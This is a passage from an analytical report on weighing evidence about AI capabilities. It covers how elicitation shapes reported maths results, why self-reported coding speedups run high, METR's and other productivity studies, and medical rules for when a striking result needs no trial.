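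The public record of the Riemann proof also doesn't show how many other famous problems people tried to solve with the model. The proof could have come from a model that can now solve most of them, given a good mathematician and a few months, or from one that failed on twenty others.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting an AI system to show what it can do. It includes the wording of the prompt, the tools and computing time the system gets, the number of tries, and how someone picks and checks the best answer. Two people using the same model can get very different results, and both may report them honestly.

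Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, so they learned to word prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price also developed a routine of asking a chatbot for a solution, pasting the answer into a fresh chat to be checked, and repeating this until he had something that looked workable.

Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions, so he can hardly have given the model the key ideas. He did pick the problems, run the loop and decide when to stop, and Barreto helped him find mathematicians willing to check the results. The ideas may well have been the model's, but it produced them within a routine that Price ran. Someone who reads that GPT-5.2 solved an Erdős problem "autonomously" may instead picture a person typing in a question and getting a proof back.

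Clumsy use can make a model look less capable than it is. A professor who pastes in a problem once, mentions that it has been open since 1981, and gets nonsense back may conclude that the model can't do research. Experts in a subject aren't necessarily skilled at using the tool. Until May 2026, most of the new Erdős solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates with public models rather than from company laboratories with better ones, which surprised Bloom. Skill may be part of the reason, but hobbyists as a group may also have made far more attempts.

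The way researchers design a test can also hide a model's ability. Epoch AI's test required proofs in Lean, which can take a lot of work to write even after the argument has been found. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the written argument took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model that finds such an argument but uses up its $300 budget while formalising it scores zero. Epoch AI acknowledges this and reports its 3% figure as the result for one set-up and one budget.

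Companies increasingly build loops like Price's into their software, so that the user no longer has to run them. The same success might have needed a patient student who knew the tricks in early 2026 but only one prompt in October, so honest reports of it can look different. Reports of failure also go out of date quickly. "I tried it and it couldn't do this" describes one person's method with one model on one day, and a reader who doesn't know the method can't tell whether the model or the user caused the failure.

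## Whether users can judge their own gains: the case of coding

Nobody can check a programmer's claim that AI made them three times as fast the way Lean checks a proof, because the claim rests on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

Small errors in that guess can greatly change the estimated saving. If a job took two hours with AI, and the programmer thinks it would have taken three without it, give or take an hour, the saving could be anywhere from zero to two hours.

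Users may even find it hard to say how long a task took with AI. Waiting for an agent may feel like less effort than typing, so an hour of waiting may seem shorter. In a later experiment by METR, some developers had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on unrelated tasks while the agent was running. People also choose different tasks once they have AI, which makes this month's work hard to compare with last year's.

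Developers notice how quickly they write a change, but their colleagues spend the extra time that Chen and Stratton found in code review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes a similar pattern in records of 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains did. Both sets of records come from companies that sell analytics to software teams and benefit when managers worry about hidden problems.

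### METR's trial of early 2025

In the trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 jobs on open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The projects had strict quality standards and typically over a million lines of code. Developers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and then a coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

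In METR's study, a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 when developers could use it. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and afterward they still believed it had taken 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning, whom METR paid more for closer guesses, were even further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they misjudged the difference AI made. They probably lost time because of this mistake, since they were free to work without AI and would presumably have done so if they had noticed it slowing them down.

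The idea that waiting feels easier than typing explains at most part of this. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it and another 9% checking and cleaning up its output. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, but another noticed no difference. Still, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, so they presumably liked something about it.

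Liking a tool is weak evidence that it saves time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was only 0.34, and over 100 engineers who reported saving two hours or more were neutral or dissatisfied.

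### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain: METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgement is better established, since even a 2% slowdown would be 22 percentage points away from the 20% saving they believed they had made. The result also didn't depend much on how METR measured time. When Becker and colleagues used the length of screen recordings instead of the developers' self-reported hours, the slowdown on those jobs was 25% rather than 24%.

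The developers also knew their code unusually well, so an assistant had less to add. Becker and colleagues agree this matters. AI seemed to slow developers down more on the kinds of job they knew best, and one developer using a tool for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. The trial is therefore compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. But familiarity doesn't explain why the developers misjudged AI's effect. If anything, people with five years on a project should be better than most at estimating how long a job on it would take without AI.

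Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, which counts against the explanation that developers may have slowed down because they used the tool badly. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience sped up by roughly 25%, which suggested that practice might eventually help. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including that person reduces the speedup for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero, though a group of two is too small for either figure to mean much.

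The most serious limitation now is the age of the tools, so the 19% slowdown should not be quoted as the effect of AI on programmers today. The developers mostly used some of the best models available at the time, but those models are now far out of date. A participant who works on the website LessWrong writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models became strikingly more capable soon after the trial. METR's follow-up experiment suggests that the original developers have probably become faster with AI. In the November 2026 pilot, METR found that people worked nearly twice as fast on one job with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6, which is itself much newer than any model in the trial.

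METR (2025) had considered announcing the result by stressing the gap between AI's expected and actual effects, rather than whether it sped developers up or slowed them down. That description would have stayed relevant for longer, because the slowdown was specific to the developers and tools studied, whereas even a developer with a much better tool can't see how the same job would have gone without it.

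### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, which METR asked about in three ways.

Both kinds of answer could be right. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer therefore produces 4 documents a day either way, but AI raises the number of code changes from 0.8 to 4 a day.

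| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer would today's work have taken without AI? | (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) ÷ 8 | 3 times |
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work with AI? | 8 ÷ (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) | 1.67 times |
| How much more valuable is the day's work? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |

The last row assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, so code without documents is worth little. METR chose this formula as an illustration. Under broader assumptions, the gain in value still lies between the two gains in speed. An engineer who reports being "three times as fast" is then right about today's work, but a manager who expects three times the value will get less.

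One of those assumptions is that people know how much AI helps on each task when they decide how to spend their time. The developers in the trial misjudged this, so the gain in value could be lower than either figure for speed.

When AI makes it easy to do a job that nobody would otherwise have done, the speedup can be far larger than the gain in value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such jobs "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*. One of them began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. An app that would have taken him months now takes minutes. But he hadn't thought an app worth months of work, or even the smaller effort that earlier AI tools required, so the gain in value is modest.

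A few hours of work that AI greatly speeds up can account for most of the speedup someone reports for a whole week. METR describes someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times.

Asking about value removes this problem, but people still have to guess. METR designed two of its value questions to get roughly the same answer, but they didn't. It also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this was more a gain in quantity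 than in value.

Respondents also thought, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was under way. They were different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so this doesn't contradict the slowdown.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overestimate, or overcorrected. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more accurate than other people, but the survey can't settle this because it didn't measure actual gains.

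### Transcripts as an upper bound

METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of the work itself, using 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who had used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce the parts that succeeded. To estimate the time staff actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

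METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the staff became. Some of the transcripts are of "Cadillac tasks", which the staff wouldn't have done without AI. In a sample of one person's work, these made up about 47% of the estimated time. The staff also know their own work better than the imaginary engineer does, so they would have needed less time without AI than the model estimated. Finally, they code for only part of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as productive over the whole day. Epoch AI used language models to make a similar estimate of engineers' effort and also calls the implied saving an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

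The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. This could be a real advantage that people running one agent don't get, or it could mean that the person did more low-value work.

Several of the staff also estimated their own speedup on a few days, and every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts. The language model tended to overestimate. In most of 34 test cases, its estimate of how long the job would take without AI was higher than a person's. The self-reports were more cautious, but they came from METR employees, who had more reason than most to be careful.

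### Other surveys and studies

Published results on coding assistants are also more favorable when developers judge their own productivity. Wittig and Mailach classified 167 results by direction. Of those based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. For objective measures, such as recorded times or counts of code changes, the figures were 55% and 14%.

Some of the difference may come from the questions. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean either that AI changed nothing or that it made things worse. Wittig and Mailach call their statistical comparison exploratory, partly because many results came from the same papers. The comparison also counts only the direction of each result, so readers can't use it to decide how much to discount a claim of "three times as fast".

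Trends in self-reports are also hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Models improved a great deal over that year, so they probably didn't become that much worse at saving time.

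The two percentages are comparable only if Atlassian put the same question to similar people in both years, and the headline figures don't show whether it did. If 80% of heavy AI users and 10% of light users save ten hours, a sample with 83% heavy users would give 68% and one with 23% would give 26%, without any change in anyone's savings. That would be a very large change in who answered, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The cut-off could also exaggerate a small decline, because someone whose estimate falls from ten hours to nine is no longer counted. Developers may also have begun to count the time they spend correcting AI, or to compare this year's tools with last year's instead of with no AI at all. The fall is therefore poor evidence either that AI now saves less time or that developers have become better judges.

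### Whether a fixed discount is defensible

METR's early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that collected a self-report and an experimental result from the same people on the same measure. It supplies only one pair of averages, which is not enough to establish a rule for converting self-reported gains into real ones. On average, developers believed that a job that would take 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119.

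Several rules fit that pair perfectly. Suppose a developer now reports working three times as fast, which means doing a 100-minute job in 33 minutes:

| Rule that fits the trial | Corrected time | Corrected speed |
|---|---|---|
| Add 39 minutes for every 100 minutes of work without AI | 72 minutes | 1.4 times as fast |
| Multiply the reported time by 119 ÷ 80 | 50 minutes | 2.0 times as fast |
| Ignore the report and use the trial's result | 119 minutes | 0.84 times as fast |

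The trial can't show which rule is right, because that would require results from people with larger and smaller real gains. Even if multiplying is correct, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, which gives corrected speeds from 2.4 down to 1.7 times.

The error may also change with the tools. Developers in early 2025 mostly worked alongside an assistant in an editor and saw much of what it did. Someone who now hands a job to several agents and comes back later is judging from a different experience, and might overestimate the gain by more or less. The people making the reports change too. If METR's staff already lower their estimates because they know about the trial, a reader who applies the standard discount will correct for the same error twice.

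The surveys are another reason to distrust a single number. Most engineers at BNY Mellon reported saving less than an hour a week, while most developers in the earlier of Atlassian's two survey years reported saving at least ten hours. Some of that difference may be real, since tools and jobs vary, but halving both answers would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

Self-reported speed gains are still likely to be too high on average. The trial and the published research both suggest this, and METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, although the surveys are mostly more recent and so cover better tools. The size of the discount should depend on how the person arrived at the number. A developer who did ten similar migrations by hand last year and logged the hours has a baseline, so their estimate deserves a much smaller discount than one from a developer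 who has never done a migration without AI.

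## What controlled studies measure and where they fail

Few developers have logged enough work done without AI to have a baseline. A controlled study creates one by withholding AI from comparable people or on comparable tasks. By late 2025, however, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid to.

### Developers who would not give up AI

The trial in which AI slowed developers down used tools from early 2025, so METR started another experiment that August with newer ones. METR (2026) collected data from 57 experienced developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 open-source projects. As before, METR randomly assigned each task the developers submitted to either allow or forbid AI.

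The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). The recruits seemed to gain less even though they worked on more of the newer and smaller projects, where critics of the first trial had expected AI to help more. The difference may be chance, because there were only ten returning developers and the recruits' interval lies inside theirs.

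METR doesn't trust either number. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, because being assigned to do it without AI would be so painful. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

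The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who held tasks back, but the size of the error depends on how much of the work is missing. Suppose AI cuts the time for the missing tasks by 90%, as in that developer's example, and for everything else by 4%. The true saving is then 13% if the missing tasks would take up a tenth of all working hours without AI, and 33% if they would take up a third. METR thinks only a minority of tasks are missing, which limits the error but still leaves a wide range.

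METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound on AI's benefit. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most, and there is some reason to doubt that, because developers in the first trial were badly wrong about AI's average effect. Still, it is easier to tell which jobs an agent is good at than to estimate how much time it saves overall, so METR is probably right about the direction. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* looks at how much AI's effect varies between developers and tasks, because METR's explanation depends on that variation. If AI helped equally with every task, holding some back would not affect the estimates.

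Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly gave up on the long ones, the finished tasks would understate how long work takes without AI, making AI look less useful than it is. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the recorded times weren't always for equivalent work.

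METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them, which would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise because developers differ so much.

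Even without these problems, a trial's confidence interval allows only for chance in which people and tasks were sampled, not for differences in AI's effect between settings. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeats of METR's first trial might find if the true effect varied between settings as much as it does in medical and economic trials. The 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more. The assumed variation comes from other fields and may not suit software, but it is one explanation for how a careful trial can find a slowdown while honest users elsewhere report large gains from the same tools.

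### One task for everyone

Studies can also give everyone the same task, as METR did in its November 2026 pilot, where participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a model-training script. Because everyone had one of the two models, keen AI users had no reason to refuse to take part, and because there was only one task, participants couldn't keep some tasks out of the study. But the pilot only compared the two models, so it can't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

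The pilot's speed-up of 1.8 times might have been different if METR had compared the two groups earlier or later. The timing could matter if, for example, most of the improvement came from one idea that Fable 5 suggested early on. The estimate is also based on people's hours and leaves out the cost of running the models.

A program's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try a change, quickly see whether it helped and try again. Work without a clear score may gain less from a better model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, cites an experiment on assigned consulting, data-analysis and management tasks in which each year of model progress cut working time by about 8%. In METR's pilot, a model released in June cut working time by 45% compared with one released in February. The choice of task could account for much of the difference, though progress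 may simply have been faster in 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Hua's own study covers work that developers chose for themselves. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export-control directive forced the company to withdraw the model from all customers. Before access returned on 1 July, most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks.

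The study uses public records from GitHub, a code-hosting site where developers propose changes to a project's code, called pull requests. Hua measured the share of pull requests that people merged into the project within seven days.

Much of the gap in merge rates between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came from differences in who used each model and in which projects. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the changes that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, the newer model. When Hua compared only changes by the same developer in the same project, the 2.5-point gap shrank to 0.9 points, small enough to be chance.

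The suspension allowed a better comparison, because it took Fable 5 away from people who had chosen it. Hua followed 297 of them, along with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, and applied a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same period. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Group | Merge rate with Fable 5 available | Merge rate during the suspension | Change |
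|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | 94% | 91% | −3 points |
| Opus 4.8 users | 92% | 91% | −1 point |

The Opus users lost nothing on 12 June, so their one-point fall must have another cause, such as the start of the holiday season. If that cause affected the Fable users equally, losing Fable 5 caused the other two points of their fall. The method therefore assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension, though the rates themselves can differ.

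In the real data, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua tested the assumption of parallel movement by comparing the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the estimate should have been about zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger in size than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the suspension provides little evidence about effects of one or two points.

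The developers also used Fable 5 less than one might expect, naming it in 82% of their changes in the first three days but only 27% after it became available again. Until 7 July, subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Adjusting for this limited use, Hua estimates that using Fable 5 for a change raised its chance of a merge by 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

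A bigger problem is that the merge rate was already close to its maximum (a ceiling effect). Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were getting 92.7% of their changes merged, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. Halving the unmerged changes would have added about 3.7 points, which is inside the interval for access to Fable 5. The interval for actual use extends to 8.0 points, so it doesn't exclude even a model that gets every change merged.

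A merge is also a weak sign of quality. In a sample of 2,019 changes, Hua found that their authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from proposal to merge was under half an hour. Independent reviewers are much stricter. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A study that used such reviewers would have far more room to detect improvement from a better model.

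The merge rate doesn't measure time either. A billing migration counts as one merged change whether it took an evening or a month.

Hua anticipated some of these objections. About 74% of the Fable users' changes had merged within an hour of being proposed, so that measure had room to rise, but the estimated effect of Fable 5 on it was zero (−5.8 to +5.8). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, in which 1,208 developers switched from one Claude model to a newer one. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). They were already getting 95% of their changes merged, which left room for a gain of five points, but the interval excludes gains above 0.2 points, so the ceiling doesn't explain this result. The number of changes they merged each week, which has no maximum, rose by a statistically insignificant 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch (−4.9% to +10.2%).

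These upgrade results are the stronger part of the study, although the developers chose when to switch. They make it unlikely that a typical new model greatly increases the number of changes developers merge in the first week. They don't rule out that developers saved time, since they could have merged the same number of changes in fewer hours. Hua's title is therefore too strong if "work done" includes anything besides merged code.

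Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents jobs that the older model can already do, in which case a better model has little to add. This may also explain why METR's pilot came out so differently. A script can nearly always run a bit faster, so a stronger model can keep finding improvements, whereas a small bug needs fixing only once. The pilot's older model, Opus 4.6, was also further behind Fable 5 than Opus 4.8 was. A developer who reports that Fable 5 did something no earlier model could do may therefore be right, even if such jobs are too rare to affect the average merge rate.

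### From more code to more finished work

Microsoft's rollout of coding agents in early 2026 produced a much clearer gain. For *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Microsoft researchers followed engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January. Over the next 115 days, these engineers merged 24% more changes than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%).

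To estimate what adopters would have produced without the tools, the researchers used a technique called synthetic control. They divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups, combined the groups' daily output so that it tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months, and projected that combination forward. As a check, they pretended that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and got an effect of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). The gain lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance.

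But the engineers chose whether to use the agents. A synthetic control can account for adopters having always been more productive, but not for an engineer who starts using an agent because a big project begins that week. The researchers also found that engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. They treat this only as an association, since people may use agents most when the work suits them.

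If adopters produce more code, their colleagues have more to review and less time to write their own. Some of those colleagues could be in the control group, and any fall in their output would make the adopters' gain look bigger than it was.

Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, including an assistant in their code editor, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Use of GitHub's Copilot CLI was associated with a 25% gain and use of Claude Code with 11%, a result that is convenient for their employer. Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, so the two groups may have differed in their work as well as their tools.

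Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms suggests that 24% more merged changes may not mean 24% more software. Their data come from the analytics company Jellyfish and cover about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences to compare firms that had adopted it with firms that hadn't yet. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more proposed changes, the latter close to Microsoft's figure. But Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in completed tasks or whole projects, and their estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%.

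Bigger tasks do not appear to explain why firms completed the same number of them. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed. They attribute the lack of extra output mainly to the bottleneck at code review.

Their weakest assumption is that adopting and non-adopting firms would otherwise have developed similarly. They argue that a firm's adoption date depends heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm that expects a busy year could speed up the approval.

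The results also understate the gain for people who use agents, because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool. If half of them use it and each produces 40% more, the firm's output rises by only 20%. The results also don't rule out an increase in finished work of up to 12%, which would be worth a lot to a software company. And because agents were new, many firms had had little time by March 2026 to change how they review code.

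### The users, work and models that studies miss

If hours stayed the same, Microsoft's main estimate of 24% more merged changes would mean 19% less time per change, almost exactly what METR found for its returning developers. The figures are this close even though selection would tend to push them apart. METR's experiment lost many of the keenest users, which would make it underestimate the average gain, while Microsoft's estimate came entirely from people who were using agents in the first week, which would make it overestimate the gain. The intervals are wide and the studies measured different outcomes, so the agreement is probably a coincidence and shouldn't make anyone more confident in either figure.

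Trials can also include too many people who hardly use the tool. Hua cites a large field experiment in which only 44% of the developers who received an AI tool at one company had adopted it after 29 weeks. A trial like this measures the effect of offering the tool. If the offer raised average output by 5%, and only the 44% who adopted the tool benefited, their average gain would be about 11%. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the 5% figure. Someone judging an enthusiast's report should start from the 11%, though individual gains may have been far higher or lower.

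New kinds of work are harder to measure, because a trial needs someone to do the same job without AI. Some developers told METR that they attempted different types of task once they had agents. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, which they said they would never otherwise have done. In a trial, half of the engineers with such a project would have to split it by hand. Most would presumably drop out or leave the project off their task list, so the trial would miss the work that AI had made possible.

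Long projects are similarly hard to study. Tasks in METR's first trial took two hours on average, but in April 2026 METR published evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. At METR's lower rate of $50 an hour, paying one developer for three 40-hour weeks would cost $6,000, and a comparison group of 20 would cost $120,000. METR would also have to find 20 developers willing to spend three weeks on something an agent could do for them.

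By the time a study comes out, newer models have usually replaced the ones it covers. Hua lists eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026, about one a month. Microsoft's data end in April and Chen and Stratton's in March, so neither study includes Fable 5. Hua didn't have to recruit participants or get their consent, and still finished collecting data four months after the suspension ended. Investigators with access to a company's internal records can be quicker, as METR was with its October assessment of Anthropic, but that assessment was not a trial.

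*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The delay doesn't affect every finding equally. An estimate of how much time AI saves on a two-hour task can be out of date within months. Chen and Stratton's finding about code review should last longer, because a model that only writes code faster gives reviewers more to read. It would go out of date if firms let AI do much of the reviewing or stopped reviewing most changes.

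Delay is more dangerous when a study informs decisions about safety. Officials who rely on an old biology trial may underestimate how much a newer model could help someone who wants to do harm, while a company that relies on an old software trial may miss out on some productivity. Luca Righetti, who helped run a randomised trial of AI in biology, published five lessons from it about the role of such trials in safety testing through METR in February 2026.

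## When a result is striking enough to need no trial

Some treatments have worked so well that no one thought a formal trial worthwhile. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as insulin for a life-threatening complication of diabetes and adrenaline for severe allergic shock. Patients had nearly always done badly before these treatments, and did much better with them. Doctors have argued for decades about when to believe such a result without a trial, and some reports about AI sound just as dramatic.

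### The signal-to-noise rule

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out easily.

Suppose the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and the kiss worked within one such period. Then

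rate ratio = rate of success with treatment ÷ rate without it = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440.

The bead didn't move in the two hours, but a count of zero would mean dividing by zero, so Glasziou and colleagues count half a success. They also calculate that if the bead was going to come out at some point anyway, the chance that it did so during those ten seconds is 1 in 720.

The signal is the effect of the treatment, and the noise is the change that would happen without it. A port-wine stain, a kind of red birthmark, has little noise because it hardly changes for years. If one has looked the same for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the rate ratio is 80. Migraine and asthma are much noisier, since someone who improves after taking a pill may have been about to improve anyway. A treatment for a condition that comes and goes therefore needs a larger effect to stand out.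 One operation for heartburn has a large enough effect. Before surgery 95% of patients had abnormal results on tests of the gullet, and afterwards 5% did, a ratio of about 20. The operation clearly works, but a trial would be needed to show whether it works better than drugs.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an effect is very probably real if the ratio is above 10 and such a difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They chose 10 because simulations suggest that a hidden factor would have to be implausibly powerful to produce ratios beyond about 5 to 10. Studies without random assignment badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but the apparent effects in those studies were only about twofold.

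### Single reports of side effects

Doctors often first learn of a drug's side effects from a report on one or a few patients. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) took 52 first reports of suspected reactions published in four leading medical journals in 1963 and checked how they had turned out 18 years later. Of the 52 reports, 47 were anecdotes and five came from planned studies.

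Venning judged 28 of the 47 anecdotes convincing from the reports alone. Of the other 19, researchers had confirmed seven and failed to confirm 12. He counts 35 of the 47 (74%) as clearly correct, but he accepted 28 of those because he found them convincing, so the figure doesn't show that his criteria work. The 7 out of 19 (37%) is a better measure of how often unconvincing anecdotes are confirmed. Some of the 12 may still have been right, because eight involved conditions so rare that a real link could have gone unnoticed.

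He proposed that regulators should give more credit to a report if at least one of these is true:

- The reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, which doctors call a rechallenge.
- The drug's known chemistry or action would explain the reaction.
- The reaction was immediate.
- It occurred where the drug entered the body.
- The drug was already known to cause it when given in another way.
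- Several patients had the same very rare reaction.

The last criterion doesn't work for common complaints. Doctors kept reporting hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, but many women lose hair anyway, so Venning didn't count the extra reports as confirmation. A 1963 report correctly linked the pill to heart attacks, but it was also unconvincing at the time. The link took seven years to confirm and 13 to be generally accepted.

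Many suspicions are never followed up. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, looked at 63 reactions that doctors had reported in 1997. By 2003, researchers had not evaluated 52 of them in any more detail, and controlled data supported only three. The number of confirmations is therefore low mostly because researchers had not followed up most of the reports.

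Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a well-documented case can sometimes prove the cause by itself. They describe four kinds:

- The damage contains the drug, as when a kidney stone consists mainly of the drug triamterene.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with a mouth ulcer from aspirin applied there.
- A physical test reproduces the damage, for example by putting the drug on a patch of skin and shining light on it.
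- The patient has an infection from the same microbe that was in the product.

Details matter because a stone with only a trace of triamterene could have formed without the drug. Hauben worked for the drug company Pfizer, which had no obvious reason to want reports of harm believed more easily. But he and Aronson say other studies are needed to find out how often a proven reaction happens.

### How GRADE treats large effects

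Many medical guideline writers use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and studies without random assignment start at low. Guyatt and colleagues explain that a large effect can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence. Reviewers consider raising it one level if an outcome is more than twice as common in one group as in the other, and two levels if it is five times as common. For example, studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts, which justifies raising the rating one level.

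The case is also stronger when the response is quick or when the condition steadily gets worse without treatment. *GRADE guidelines* (2011), an earlier paper in which the system's developers set out these rules, lists both.

These thresholds are lower than Glasziou's tenfold ratio, but they apply to sound studies with a comparison group and a reasonably precise result. The *GRADE Handbook* also advises caution when the outcome is subjective, especially if the people judging it knew who had received the treatment. A practitioner report usually lacks a comparison group, and its author always knows who used AI. Under GRADE, a collection of such cases would normally count as very low-quality evidence. Comparing them with past results hardly helps, because other things may have changed since.

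A comparison group adds little if everyone knows what would have happened without the treatment. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, say that a control group can't improve the evidence when untreated patients are almost certain to die soon. Their logic is sound, though one of the three works for ZOLL, a defibrillator maker that benefits from it.

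### Three AI claims

Taken together, these rules suggest that a report can do without a trial if four premises hold:

1. The background is stable, so we know what would have happened without AI.
2. The result came soon after someone used AI.
3. The effect is larger than any plausible bias.
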